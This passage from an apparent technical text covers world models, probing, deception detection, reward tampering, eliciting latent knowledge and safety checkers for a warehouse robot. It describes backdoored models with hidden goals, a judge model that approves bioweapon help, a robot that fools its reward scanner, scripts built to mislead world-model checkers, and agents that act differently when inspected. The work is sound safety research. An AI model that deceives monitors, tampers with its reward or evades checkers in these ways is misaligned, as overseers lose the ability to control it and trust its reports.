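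A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average ȳ, and a negative score is worse than that.

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) used 10,000 frames per game to probe two world models that had learned Atari games. IRIS predicts compressed images with a transformer, and DIAMOND generates images from noise. The table gives the best linear scores for Breakout, in which the player hits a ball with a paddle.

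| Fact | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can't find the ball in the raw pixels, so the models must have made its position easier to read. The near-perfect scores for the paddle aren't evidence of this, because the probe does equally well without a model. A linear probe can also score low when the information is present but in a form it can't read. In one layer of DIAMOND, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27, while a small neural network scored 0.91 on the same activity.

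A probe's ability to find a property depends heavily on what the model learned to predict. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a simulation in which a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. A probe for stiffness scored −0.01 when the model received touch readings but didn't have to predict them, and 0.50 when it also had to predict them.

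The same pattern appeared in recordings of a real robot arm. A probe for the current force scored 0.91 on an untrained network, which passed the sensor's information along. Training the network to predict only visual features lowered the score to −0.16, while adding force to the prediction targets kept it at 0.88. So even if a camera sees the lamp at the warehouse door, a probe may not be able to read the lamp from the latent state, and engineers may have to make the lamp a prediction target.

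### Why a readable fact may go unused

Suppose a latent state consists of two numbers, z₁ for whether the lamp is lit and z₂ for the distance to the end of the aisle. If the model predicts collisions from z₂ alone, a probe can still decode the lamp's state perfectly from z₁, even though the lamp has no effect on those predictions.

A wide network can pass a probe test without having learned anything. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed networks inputs that depended on two hidden numbers. A linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights once it was about 100 units wide. They also ran the test in reverse, measuring how much of the network's activity the two numbers could predict. At a width of 1,024, this reverse score was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for a trained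 one, and 0.99 for one whose training also penalised large weights. The ordinary probe scored about 1 on all three. A high reverse score still doesn't prove that a network uses the information, and information about a hazard may score low yet affect every decision.

Tan and colleagues compared how well probes could read each physical property from a model with whether the model used that property. They tested use by checking whether forecasts changed with the property as the simulator's outcomes did. One model correctly predicted that objects with more drag slide less far, with distance falling at 1.04 times the true rate, although a probe could barely read drag while the finger was touching the object (R² = 0.12). Another model had extra training targets that made drag almost perfectly readable while objects were sliding. Probe results alone would have favored this second model, even though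 it wrongly predicted that objects with more drag slide further.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the same mismatch between decodability and influence in vision models that count objects. Activity at the objects' positions in the middle layers influenced the answer but was hard to decode. In the final layer, activity at those positions was easy to decode but had no influence on the answer.

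A correlation between probe scores and success doesn't settle the question either. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) tested models that predict a robot's future and its actions together, on 515 instructions in 256 simulated scenes. The models tended to succeed more often on instructions whose target object a probe could read accurately. The study notes that this doesn't establish causation, and some instructions may be easier both to represent and to carry out.

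### Changing the internal variable

Engineers can test whether a model uses a fact by changing how the network represents it and measuring the effect on behaviour. One such method, amnesic probing, removes the information that a probe found. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that in the original work on this method, how accurately a probe read a fact did not necessarily match how much the task depended on that fact. The 2026 paper adds that the change must remove all of the targeted information and leave unrelated information alone.

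Engineers can also push the activity *h* along the direction ŵ that the probe found:

h′ = h + αŵ

Zhang did this in IRIS and found that larger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. Pushes along the paddle direction changed them about 16 times as much as pushes along the ball directions. But Zhang measured only the size of the change, not whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place, and a large enough push in almost any direction might disturb the predictions. Bush and colleagues gave stronger evidence in their Sokoban study, because they compared meaningful changes with random ones and checked which route the agent took.

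Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran a stricter test. Their world model has a latent state of 192 numbers and predicts how two discs move and collide. They changed the latent state once, to represent a different velocity for one disc, and let the model predict the next 12 steps without further intervention. Changing the state along only four directions was enough to produce the intended future, and the result met their preset standard of success in at least two of three newly trained models. The same method failed its controls when they tried to change a disc's position. Evidence that engineers can reliably edit one fact in a model therefore doesn't show that they can edit another.

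In the warehouse, engineers could change the latent state from "lamp off" to "lamp on". If the model uses the lamp correctly, the predicted collision risk should rise from 0 to 0.2. This would lower the value of the short aisle from 10 to −30, so the planner should switch to the long aisle. A random change of equal size to the latent state should not have this effect. Changing the lamp state should also leave the predicted battery level the same. If the predicted risk rises but the robot still enters the short aisle, the fault is in the planner or its objective.

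### Asking about chosen actions

Engineers can also use the world model to predict what would happen if the robot covered a camera, drove through the doorway or stood in front of the stop button. This is much simpler than recovering transition probabilities from an agent's choices, but it requires a model that can be queried this way. The predictions may be wrong, so engineers still have to check them against a reference.

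*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) recommends testing models on altered actions, changed objects, changed hidden states and delayed effects, and leaving some kinds of change out of the training data. Otherwise a model may do well just by producing plausible continuations of familiar sequences. The paper also proposes testing the hypothesis that models without separate representations of objects will handle familiar substitutions but do much worse with new objects and delayed effects.

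In the pushing experiments, neither probe scores nor the accuracy of ordinary forecasts predicted how well a model would forecast the effect of a new action. Tan and colleagues then kept a model's internal representation fixed and retrained only the part that makes the forecast. Its error was 0.19 when they trained it on the difference between two actions' outcomes, compared with 0.34 when they trained it to predict each future latent state. The representation already held much of the necessary information, but ordinary training had not led the forecasting part to use it.

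### White-box detection of deception

A black-box monitor judges an agent by what it writes and does, while a white-box detector reads its internal activity. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the Deception Team at FAR.AI (2026) argues that a language model that lies only when it won't be caught probably needs a consistent internal representation of the truth, which a probe might find. The team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having this goal. The model denied the goal convincingly unless the questioner gave a password, so its answers alone might never have revealed it.

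The team also built a model that gave accurate safety judgements on nearly all inputs, but always approved transcripts in which it had helped with bioweapons. A linear probe can't collude in this way because it has no goals, but it can pick out the wrong feature and fail on new kinds of cases. Training could also teach a model to hide information from the probe. The team expects ordinary reinforcement learning to teach this less readily than it teaches a model to fool a monitor that reads outputs, because the model's abilities depend on its internal representations.

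For the warehouse robot, engineers could train a probe to read whether the robot has done today's safety check, and compare the reading with the log. Suppose this detector catches 95% of false log entries and wrongly flags 1% of true ones, and that one entry in a thousand is false. Among 100,000 entries, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so fewer than 9% of its alarms would be real. (These rates are invented. The FAR.AI team's article gives none for a working detector.)

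Real error rates are hard to measure because researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks such examples for strategic deception, and describe three obstacles:

- **Habits can look like plans.** A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may have learned only that whining works, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a language model that summarised loan applications learned to describe applicants of certain nationalities more critically, after a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have acquired a habit.
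- **Role-play can look like deception.** Researchers often produce lies by placing a model in a fictional scenario, and the model may just be playing the part.
- **A prompt can change what a model believes.** A statement that looks like a lie may then be sincere.

A detector that rarely errs on habits and role-play could have a very different error rate on strategic deception. Small games such as the signalling game could provide reliable labels, but the detector would have to work on far larger networks than the ones it was trained on.

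### Tampering with the reward channel

Suppose that a scanner registers each crate the robot delivers and sends the robot its reward. Each trip is one step. If the robot always takes the long aisle, it earns 8 per trip, which is worth 8/(1 − 0.99) = 800 with γ = 0.99. The robot could instead spend five steps taping a crate's label in front of the scanner. If the trick works, the scanner will pay 10 at every later step. If it fails, the robot goes back to delivering crates. If the model gives the trick a chance *p* of working, the plan is worth

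0.99⁵ × [1,000p + 800(1 − p)]

which is more than 800 if *p* is above about 0.21.

Suppose the trick's true chance of working is 0.5. A robot that estimates it at 0.1 values the plan at 780 and keeps delivering crates. A robot with an accurate model values the plan at 856 and tapes up the label, and if the trick works, it has no reason to deliver anything more. A more accurate model can't solve this problem, since the second robot's prediction is already correct. A shorter horizon removes the incentive in this case. With γ = 0.9, deliveries are worth 80, and even a trick that is certain to work is worth only 59.

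Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse when an agent has an incentive to do this. They distinguish tampering with the program that computes the reward from tampering with the information the program receives. The label trick affects only the information.

Their example of program tampering is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also change the program's settings by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward-maximising agent changes them so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, and collects everything.

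One remedy is to have the agent judge future states by its present reward program. Let Θₜ be the program's settings at time *t*. An ordinary agent maximises Σ R(sₜ; Θₜ), while this agent, planning at time *k*, maximises Σ R(sₜ; Θₖ). It gains nothing directly from a future program that gives more reward. But if it foresees that a new program would change its later actions, it has a reason to protect the old one. In the grid, the agent avoids the user and collects rocks.

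Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if its later actions will still follow the present reward program. It neither avoids the user nor changes the settings itself, and it collects diamonds as intended. It has no incentive to influence the program only if the program affects the world solely through the agent's actions and the reward depends on the state of the world, not on the program's later settings. A drawback is that this agent has no reason to protect its reward program from accidental damage.

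Another remedy is to make the agent learn the intended reward in a way that its actions can't bias. Everitt and colleagues consider two versions:

- **Direct learning.** The agent treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed, unknown reward. Designers must specify how feedback relates to that reward, because the agent never observes the reward itself. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction.
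- **Counterfactual reward.** The agent uses the reward program that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It must be able to predict that outcome, and it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

Both versions can leave the agent with an incentive to seek information, which could go as far as forcefully interrogating the user.

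None of these remedies stops the label trick, because the trick falsifies the reward program's input and leaves the program itself unchanged. The program could instead use the robot's whole history and stop giving reward once the robot has taped up a label. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable history-based reward exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, but writing that reward may be harder than programming the task directly.

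A more practical option is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs. The robot's model predicts that the scanner will report a delivery but that no crate will arrive. If the reward depends on the predicted crate, taping up the label only wastes five steps, and the plan is worth at most 0.99⁵ × 800 = 761. This approach requires observations that sometimes reveal whether crates arrive, because otherwise nothing trains the model to represent them. The agent must also have no incentive to alter its own model, which the assumption about later actions can ensure. Finally, the reward program must read the beliefs correctly, or the agent can seek out beliefs that the program misreads.

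### Eliciting latent knowledge

Working out what a model represents is a research problem in its own right. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain it with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. A world model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a planner carries out the sequence whose video they rate highest. The diamond looks just as safe in the video if a thief replaces it with a perfect fake or puts a picture in front of the camera. If the model predicts the video correctly because it represents what the thief will do, it contains information that the raters don't have.

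To extract this information, engineers could add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would answer those cases correctly. One is a direct translator, which expresses the model's internal state in human terms. The other is a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe.

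| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it behind a picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

If training covers only the first two rows, the reporters score equally well. If people sometimes mislabel the training cases, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

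Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work in the worst case, and rejected a proposal as soon as they found a plausible situation where it would fail. The table lists their main proposals.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| A person tries to fool other people and labels the results truthfully. | The reporter simulates an extremely thorough person, who still misses tricks that no human understands. |
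| AI assistants help people understand more. | Training may discover facts more cheaply than assistants can explain them. |
| People adopt the best predictive model that a search can find. | That model may contain nothing that people recognise as a diamond. |
| Training favours simple reporters. | If the world model is large enough, translating it is more complicated than simulating a person. |
| Training favours fast reporters. | Simulating a person may be faster if the training questions are easy. |
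| Training penalises reporters that rely on the finished video. | The model may establish what people will believe before it establishes what is true. |
| Training favours reporters that work with only one world model. | A human simulator can check which model it is attached to and give nonsense answers for any other. |
| Training penalises answers that are inconsistent across situations. | The reporter may learn to look consistent. |

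The proposals may still work in practice despite these counterexamples. Christiano and colleagues were most hopeful about favouring fast reporters, because a translator can reuse work the world model has already done, while a simulator must compute the human's view separately. They didn't settle whether the right training questions would make this speed advantage large enough. *ELK prize results*, a later ARC publication, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a direct translator can give different answers for situations that look identical on camera. A reporter could exploit this reward by randomly varying its answers.

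More recently, the FAR.AI team proposed making a model give a chosen answer and checking whether a lie detector responds. For example, engineers could make the model answer "yes" when asked whether it has told users what they would want to hear if they had full information. The team doesn't yet know whether this is practical. The detector would also have to learn from lies that people can recognise, so it could learn to detect what looks false to people, which is the same problem as with the human simulator.

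Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from the evaluator's beliefs instead. In an early experiment, a robot hand earned approval by hovering in front of a ball, because people watching a video thought it was holding the ball. If engineers know what the evaluators believed, they can count the approval in favour of grasping and not hovering. Lang and Forré describe an event by a list of features, such as "crate delivered" and "label taped up", and assume that a person assigns a value Rᵢ to each. The event's true value and the person's feedback are then

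true value = Σ λᵢRᵢ and feedback = Σ εᵢRᵢ

where λᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is present and εᵢ is how strongly the person believes it is present. Engineers who know the beliefs εᵢ can use the feedback to work out the values. If managers see only the scanner's log and never suspect tampering, their feedback reveals how much they value deliveries but nothing about how much they object to a taped-up label. If they also see footage of a robot taping up a label, their reaction supplies the missing value. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluators' beliefs cover, in a linear sense, every combination of features that can occur.

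This work is theoretical, and nobody has an exact model of what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to build a broader model that includes the evaluators' actual beliefs as a special case. A simulator of human beliefs could therefore be useful for learning what people value, even though it would fail as a reporter. But to apply those values to a new trip, engineers still need to know whether the robot has taped up the label, which they can't learn from the managers' beliefs.

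## Using a world model to check actions before they are taken

An accurate world model can help a robot deceive its overseers, but engineers can also use one to supervise the robot. Before the robot acts, a separate system uses the model to predict the result of the proposed action, and blocks the action if it predicts harm. This resembles a limit on predicted harm inside the planner, but because the check is independent of the planner, it can catch the planner's mistakes if it doesn't make the same ones.

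### Shields with fixed rules

The simplest check needs no learned model. A shield compares each proposed action with rules that engineers have written, and passes, blocks or replaces it. In the warehouse, a rule could limit the robot's speed near the doorway. A robot with speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *b* stops within a distance of

vt + v²/(2b)

Suppose *t* is 0.2 seconds, *b* is 2 metres per second squared, and anyone who steps out is at least half a metre ahead of the robot. At its normal speed the robot can't stop in time, but at 1 metre per second it stops within 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 metres. A limit of 1 metre per second therefore prevents the collision. The rule works whether people step out on 2% of trips or on half of them, so nobody has to estimate that probability.

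However, the rule covers only the conditions its designers thought of. If a wet floor halves the robot's deceleration, the stopping distance grows to 0.7 metres, and the robot can hit someone while obeying the rule. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, also warn that a series of steps can be unsafe even if each step is safe. For example, the robot could obey every speed limit and then park in front of a fire exit, which a check can catch only if it predicts the consequences of the robot's actions.

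### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Applied to the warehouse, the procedure would be:

1. People decide which risks are acceptable, and engineers write the decision as a safety specification, such as "the probability of a collision within a year is below 0.001".
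2. Engineers build a world model that covers every effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, overestimates the danger when it is uncertain.
3. The verifier looks for a proof that the robot meets the specification according to the model, or for an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.
4. The robot operates only if the verifier succeeds. Monitors then check that the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't.

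A proof covers every case in the model, including those that no one has tested. An AI system can search for the proof and a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it, so people don't have to understand the robot's network or trust the system that found the proof.

The first step may be the hardest, because nobody has a complete formal definition of harm. Engineers can use a measurable substitute, but a capable planner may find actions that satisfy the substitute and still hurt someone.

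The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues rank models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator, such as Dreamer's world model, is at level 1 of 5. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 requires proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. They also point out that model errors weaken a proof. The guarantee shrinks with each step in the same way as Lobel and Parr's limit for rollouts, so a 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires a model with at most about a 0.00001 probability of error per step. The real chance of meeting the specification may be higher than the proof guarantees, since many errors do no harm.

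One objection is that the world is too complex for such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, but a model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for accurate models to exist. This last argument doesn't show that people could audit such a model, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may not be both accurate and interpretable.

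Their solution is to specify a set of things that people might do, without probabilities, and to require safety in every case. The speed limit at the doorway follows this approach because it ensures safety whenever a person steps out. The set must include everything people might do, but the model doesn't have to predict accurately which of those things they will do. The drawback is that the robot slows down on every trip, including the 98% on which nobody appears.

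### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a checker called Scientist AI, which predicts events but has no goals of its own. It has a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over those theories. It would check another system's action in three steps:

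1. The theory generator produces the plausible interpretations of a safety rule. For "do not endanger people", one interpretation might cover only collisions, while another also covers blocked fire exits.
2. The inference machine estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, the checker blocks the action.

Unlike a verifier, this checker estimates the risk of each action and doesn't need a proof. A later version of the rule also takes into account that doing nothing can be harmful. If *p* is the predicted probability of harm when the system releases an output, and *p₀* is the probability when it withholds the output, the system withholds it if

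ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] > α

where α is the threshold. For p = 0.02 and p₀ = 0.001, the left side is about 3.0.

This rule comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which also explains how the predictor could remain without goals. Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The dataset records most text as "someone claimed X" and not as "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. The paper then proves a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

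P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some predictors over others, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. With invented values of one in a million for R and 100 for C, the probability would be at most one in ten thousand. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because training never rewards such coordination.

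This argument doesn't cover the doorway, where a single underestimate is enough to cause a collision. The paper explicitly excludes honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power. Its standard of accuracy is the best estimate the data support, which may be wrong. If there is little data about the doorway, a dangerous trip can pass the check even when the predictor is honest.

### What exists in late 2026

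Neither design has been built as a complete checker for a general AI agent. The *Safeguarded AI* page of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) describes the agency's £59 million programme based on the first design. The original plan was to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this because he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary skills soon.

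ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme also dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity first. That choice has a good precedent in an earlier American programme, where formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. But software follows written instructions, so it is much easier to model than people in a warehouse.

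Scientist AI is at an earlier stage. Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build it. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* still describes the system as under construction. The 2026 safety paper lists requirements for converting ordinary text into "someone claimed X" records but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested that, as a short-term substitute, developers adapt existing language models to estimate risks and explain their estimates.

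### Testing text-based world models

Researchers can already test whether language world models such as Qwen-AgentWorld predict well enough to check a software agent's commands. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) looked for short scripts that such models mispredict, which an attacker could use to get a harmful command past a checker. Liu, Chen and colleagues call the general danger a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look certified as safe.

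The benchmark has 700 terminal scripts, 100 for each of seven possible causes of error. A free language model wrote them, to imitate an attacker with few resources. The researchers ran every script in an isolated test system with limits of 30 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory. They then asked two models, Qwen-AgentWorld (35 billion parameters) and Meta's Code World Model (CWM, 32 billion parameters), to predict the exact output and the exit code, which shows whether a script succeeded. The table shows how often the predicted output was correct.

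| What makes the script hard to predict | Can developers fix it? | Qwen-AgentWorld | CWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may run for a very long time | Not fully | 48% | 31% |
| Its result depends on chance or on which process finishes first | Not fully | 31% | 9% |
| It depends on details of the system that the model doesn't know | Not fully | 41% | 9% |
| It depends on the clock, the network or a device | Not fully | 5% | 11% |
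| Its output is very long | In principle | 25% | 16% |
| It looks like a familiar program but does something else | In principle | 91% | 31% |
| It contains instructions aimed at the model | In principle | 96% | 55% |

Imgrund and colleagues consider the first four problems fundamental. For example, no program can determine for every other program whether it will finish. Missing knowledge can be just as serious. A clean-up script may be harmless on a system with a certain setting but delete vital files on one without it, and the model may wrongly assume the setting exists.

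The study's headline failure rate of up to 95% comes from Qwen-AgentWorld's 5% score in the fourth row. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed at all from the real output, even in a detail that is usually harmless to get wrong, such as the time of day. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a checker would approve 95% of harmful commands. The study didn't measure how many harmful actions a complete system would let through, and its researchers knew of no publicly available agent system that relied on a world model.

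The exit code predictions are more worrying for a checker, because both models tended to predict success. Of the 700 scripts, 612 ended normally, so always predicting success would have been right 87% of the time. Qwen-AgentWorld was right 91% of the time and CWM 77%. Among the 75 scripts that exceeded the time or memory limit, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exit code correctly for 49% and CWM for 1%. In another test with a one-hour limit, both models underestimated the running time in 95% of cases.

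Imgrund and colleagues recommend several countermeasures:

- Give the model more information about the real system, such as its software versions and current load, and train it on varied systems.
- Train the model on misleading scripts and embedded instructions.
- Remove comments and unused code before the model sees a script. Choose random numbers and look up dates in advance, then use the same values in the prediction and the real run.
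- Ask for several predictions, since disagreement can reveal that the result depends on chance.
- Limit the text that the model may produce and the time and memory that the real program may use.

The last measure doesn't depend on a correct prediction, so it works like a fixed-rule shield. It can still cause damage if it stops a program halfway through a change. The researchers also advise treating the world model itself as untrusted, because its record of the session may include passwords that users have since deleted from the real system, and an attacker may be able to extract them.

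### When the checker and the agent make the same mistakes

Suppose the robot makes a dangerous choice in 1% of its actions, and the checker misses 5% of dangerous actions. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of actions that are dangerous and get through is

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or 0.05%. But if both systems learned from the same collision-free log, they may both predict a clear aisle. Engineers call this common-mode failure, meaning that one cause disables several safeguards at once. If the checker misses every error that the robot makes, the full 1% gets through.

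Most real cases probably lie in between. If a share *q* of the robot's errors have a cause that also misleads the checker, and the checker misses 5% of the rest, the share that gets through is

0.01 × [q + 0.05(1 − q)]

| Share of errors with a common cause | Dangerous actions that get through | Number per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05% | 5 |
| 10% | 0.145% | 14.5 |
| 50% | 0.525% | 52.5 |
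| 100% | 1% | 100 |

Even an overlap of 10% nearly triples the number of dangerous actions that get through, from 5 to 14.5. Removing the overlap would help more than improving the checker so that it misses only 1% of the other errors, which would lower the number to 10.9. The usual test won't reveal the problem, because it uses data from the same log, which also lacks the doorway. Engineers need to know how often the checker misses the dangerous actions that this particular robot proposes.

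Dalrymple and colleagues likewise multiply failure rates only when the failures are independent, and suggest combining different sensors, such as cameras and radar. A learned checker also pairs well with a speed limit, which doesn't depend on the log. An attack can also make failures overlap. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that one corrupted world model can generate harmful training data for many policies. If the same model then checks those policies, it may approve the behaviour they learned from its data.

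Repeated attempts weaken the check further. If a planner responds to each rejection with a different dangerous plan, and each plan has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is another case of model exploitation, in which the planner's search finds errors in the checker. Engineers can limit the number of attempts and stop the robot after repeated rejections.

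### The supporters' reply

Supporters of Scientist AI argue that a checker can learn from the same data as the agent without making the same mistakes. Bengio and colleagues explain that ordinary training may produce a model that relies on one theory that fits the data, even if another theory fits almost as well and predicts harm. Their checker is meant to average the predictions of both theories.

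For example, suppose that one theory says nobody uses the warehouse door, and the other says a person steps out on 2% of trips. The checker starts by giving each a probability of one half. After forty trips without a collision, the second theory still has a probability of

0.98⁴⁰ / (1 + 0.98⁴⁰) = 0.31

and the predicted risk is 0.31 × 0.02, or about 0.006. An agent that kept only the best-fitting theory would predict zero. With a threshold of 0.001, the checker would block the trip, although it learned from the same forty trips as the agent.

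The reply depends on the threshold and on the theories the checker considers. With a threshold of 0.01, the checker would approve the trip, even though the true risk is 0.02. If it had given the second theory an initial probability of 1%, the predicted risk would be about 0.00009, and even the strict threshold would let the robot through. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that no feasible search can guarantee finding every good theory. They suggest including all existing scientific theories and using a stricter threshold when the network's own estimate is uncertain. But no scientific theory covers this particular door, so someone who knows the warehouse would have to supply one.

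Blocking an action must also be safer than taking it. The robot can take a longer route if the checker stops it before it enters the aisle, but blocking an emergency manoeuvre because its outcome is uncertain may cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) goes further and claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is plausible for the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals, since coordinated deception would make its predictions less accurate. But it doesn't follow that there is no trade-off when a robot can use those predictions. The 2026 safety paper notes that its guarantees don't prevent anyone from making the predictor part of an agent. If the warehouse robot could ask the checker any question, it could ask when the next inspection will be, and a more accurate checker would give it a more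 useful answer. Engineers should therefore let the robot submit actions for approval, but not let it ask the checker questions.

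## Deciding on release and monitoring the model afterwards

A checker can block some dangerous actions, but someone still has to decide whether the warehouse robot is fit for use. Srivastava (2026) proposes a method for such decisions in *R-BED* and stresses that they concern a whole configured system, not a model. Here, the system includes the world model, the planner, the brakes, the speed limit at the doorway and the people who can stop the robot.

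### Stating a claim that a test can refute

No test can refute the claim that "the robot is safe", because the claim doesn't include a place, a time or a measure of safety. Engineers can write a release claim using the four-part template that Wang and colleagues use to summarise studies.

| Part of the claim | Example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Operating assumptions and version | Dry floor, people step out on at most 2% of trips, world model 4.2, planner 3.1, brake software 7 |
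| What the claim protects | Anyone who steps out of the doorway |
| Metric and test distribution | Collisions per trip, on real trips down the short aisle at ordinary working times |
| Deepest consequence demonstrated | Behaviour: the robot drove the trips, with a padded dummy in place of people |

The last part refers to the four levels of evidence (model, planning, behaviour and operation). If any part is missing, Wang and colleagues mark the claim as incomplete. Without the words "dry floor", for example, readers would not know that the test results don't apply after a spill.

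The claim also needs a limit, a confidence level and a unit. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), failures per demand suit a system that acts on separate requests, while failures per hour suit one that runs continuously. The unit affects how strict a limit sounds. One collision with a person per 1,000 trips may sound stricter than one every ten days, but the two limits are equal for a robot that makes 100 trips a day.

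### How many trials a release needs

Suppose the limit is one collision per 1,000 trips. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, the chance of *n* independent trips without a collision would be 0.999ⁿ. Engineers can claim 95% confidence once this chance falls to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

They therefore need 2,995 trips without a collision. For any small limit *p*, the number of trips needed is close to 3/*p*. Small tests prove much less. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure, and 5.8% after 50. To show that the robot hits less than one person a year at 100 trips a day, engineers would need about 109,000 collision-free trips, which would take three years.

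A test that allows one collision needs 4,742 trips, and engineers have to choose the rule in advance. If they plan for 2,995 trips but extend the test to 4,742 whenever they see a single collision, a robot exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The original test also fails many good robots. A robot whose true collision rate is half the limit passes it only 22% of the time.

Somebody steps out of the doorway on about 60 of the 2,995 trips. If the robot is dangerous only on those trips, the test has checked just 60 encounters, and the robot could still hit up to 4.9% of the people who step out. Engineers could reach the same limit of 0.1% of trips by staging 59 encounters with a dummy. A robot that hits 5% of people would have just under a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of getting through all 59 without a collision, and if people step out on 2% of trips, hitting 5% of them means a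 collision on 0.1% of trips. This saves thousands of trips, but it works only if the dummy moves like a person and people step out on no more than 2% of trips. If a new shift pattern raised that figure to 10%, the collision rate that the test can't rule out would rise to 0.5% of trips.

All these numbers assume independent trials, but *Physical AI* warns that shared equipment, operators and continuous operation can make robot trials correlated. Suppose engineers make 3,000 trips over ten days, and outcomes on the same day have a correlation of only 0.01. The usual correction for clustered data makes those trips equivalent to about 750 independent ones, which support a limit of 0.4%. Spreading the trips over more days and floor conditions would help more than adding trips on the same day.

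The trials may also differ from real use. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) makes this point about software agents that get more freedom once people have approved enough of their actions. The operator needs to know how often such an agent fails without review, but the record only shows its failure rate under review. If a robot behaves differently when it expects an inspection, 3,000 supervised trips could provide almost no evidence about how it behaves unsupervised.

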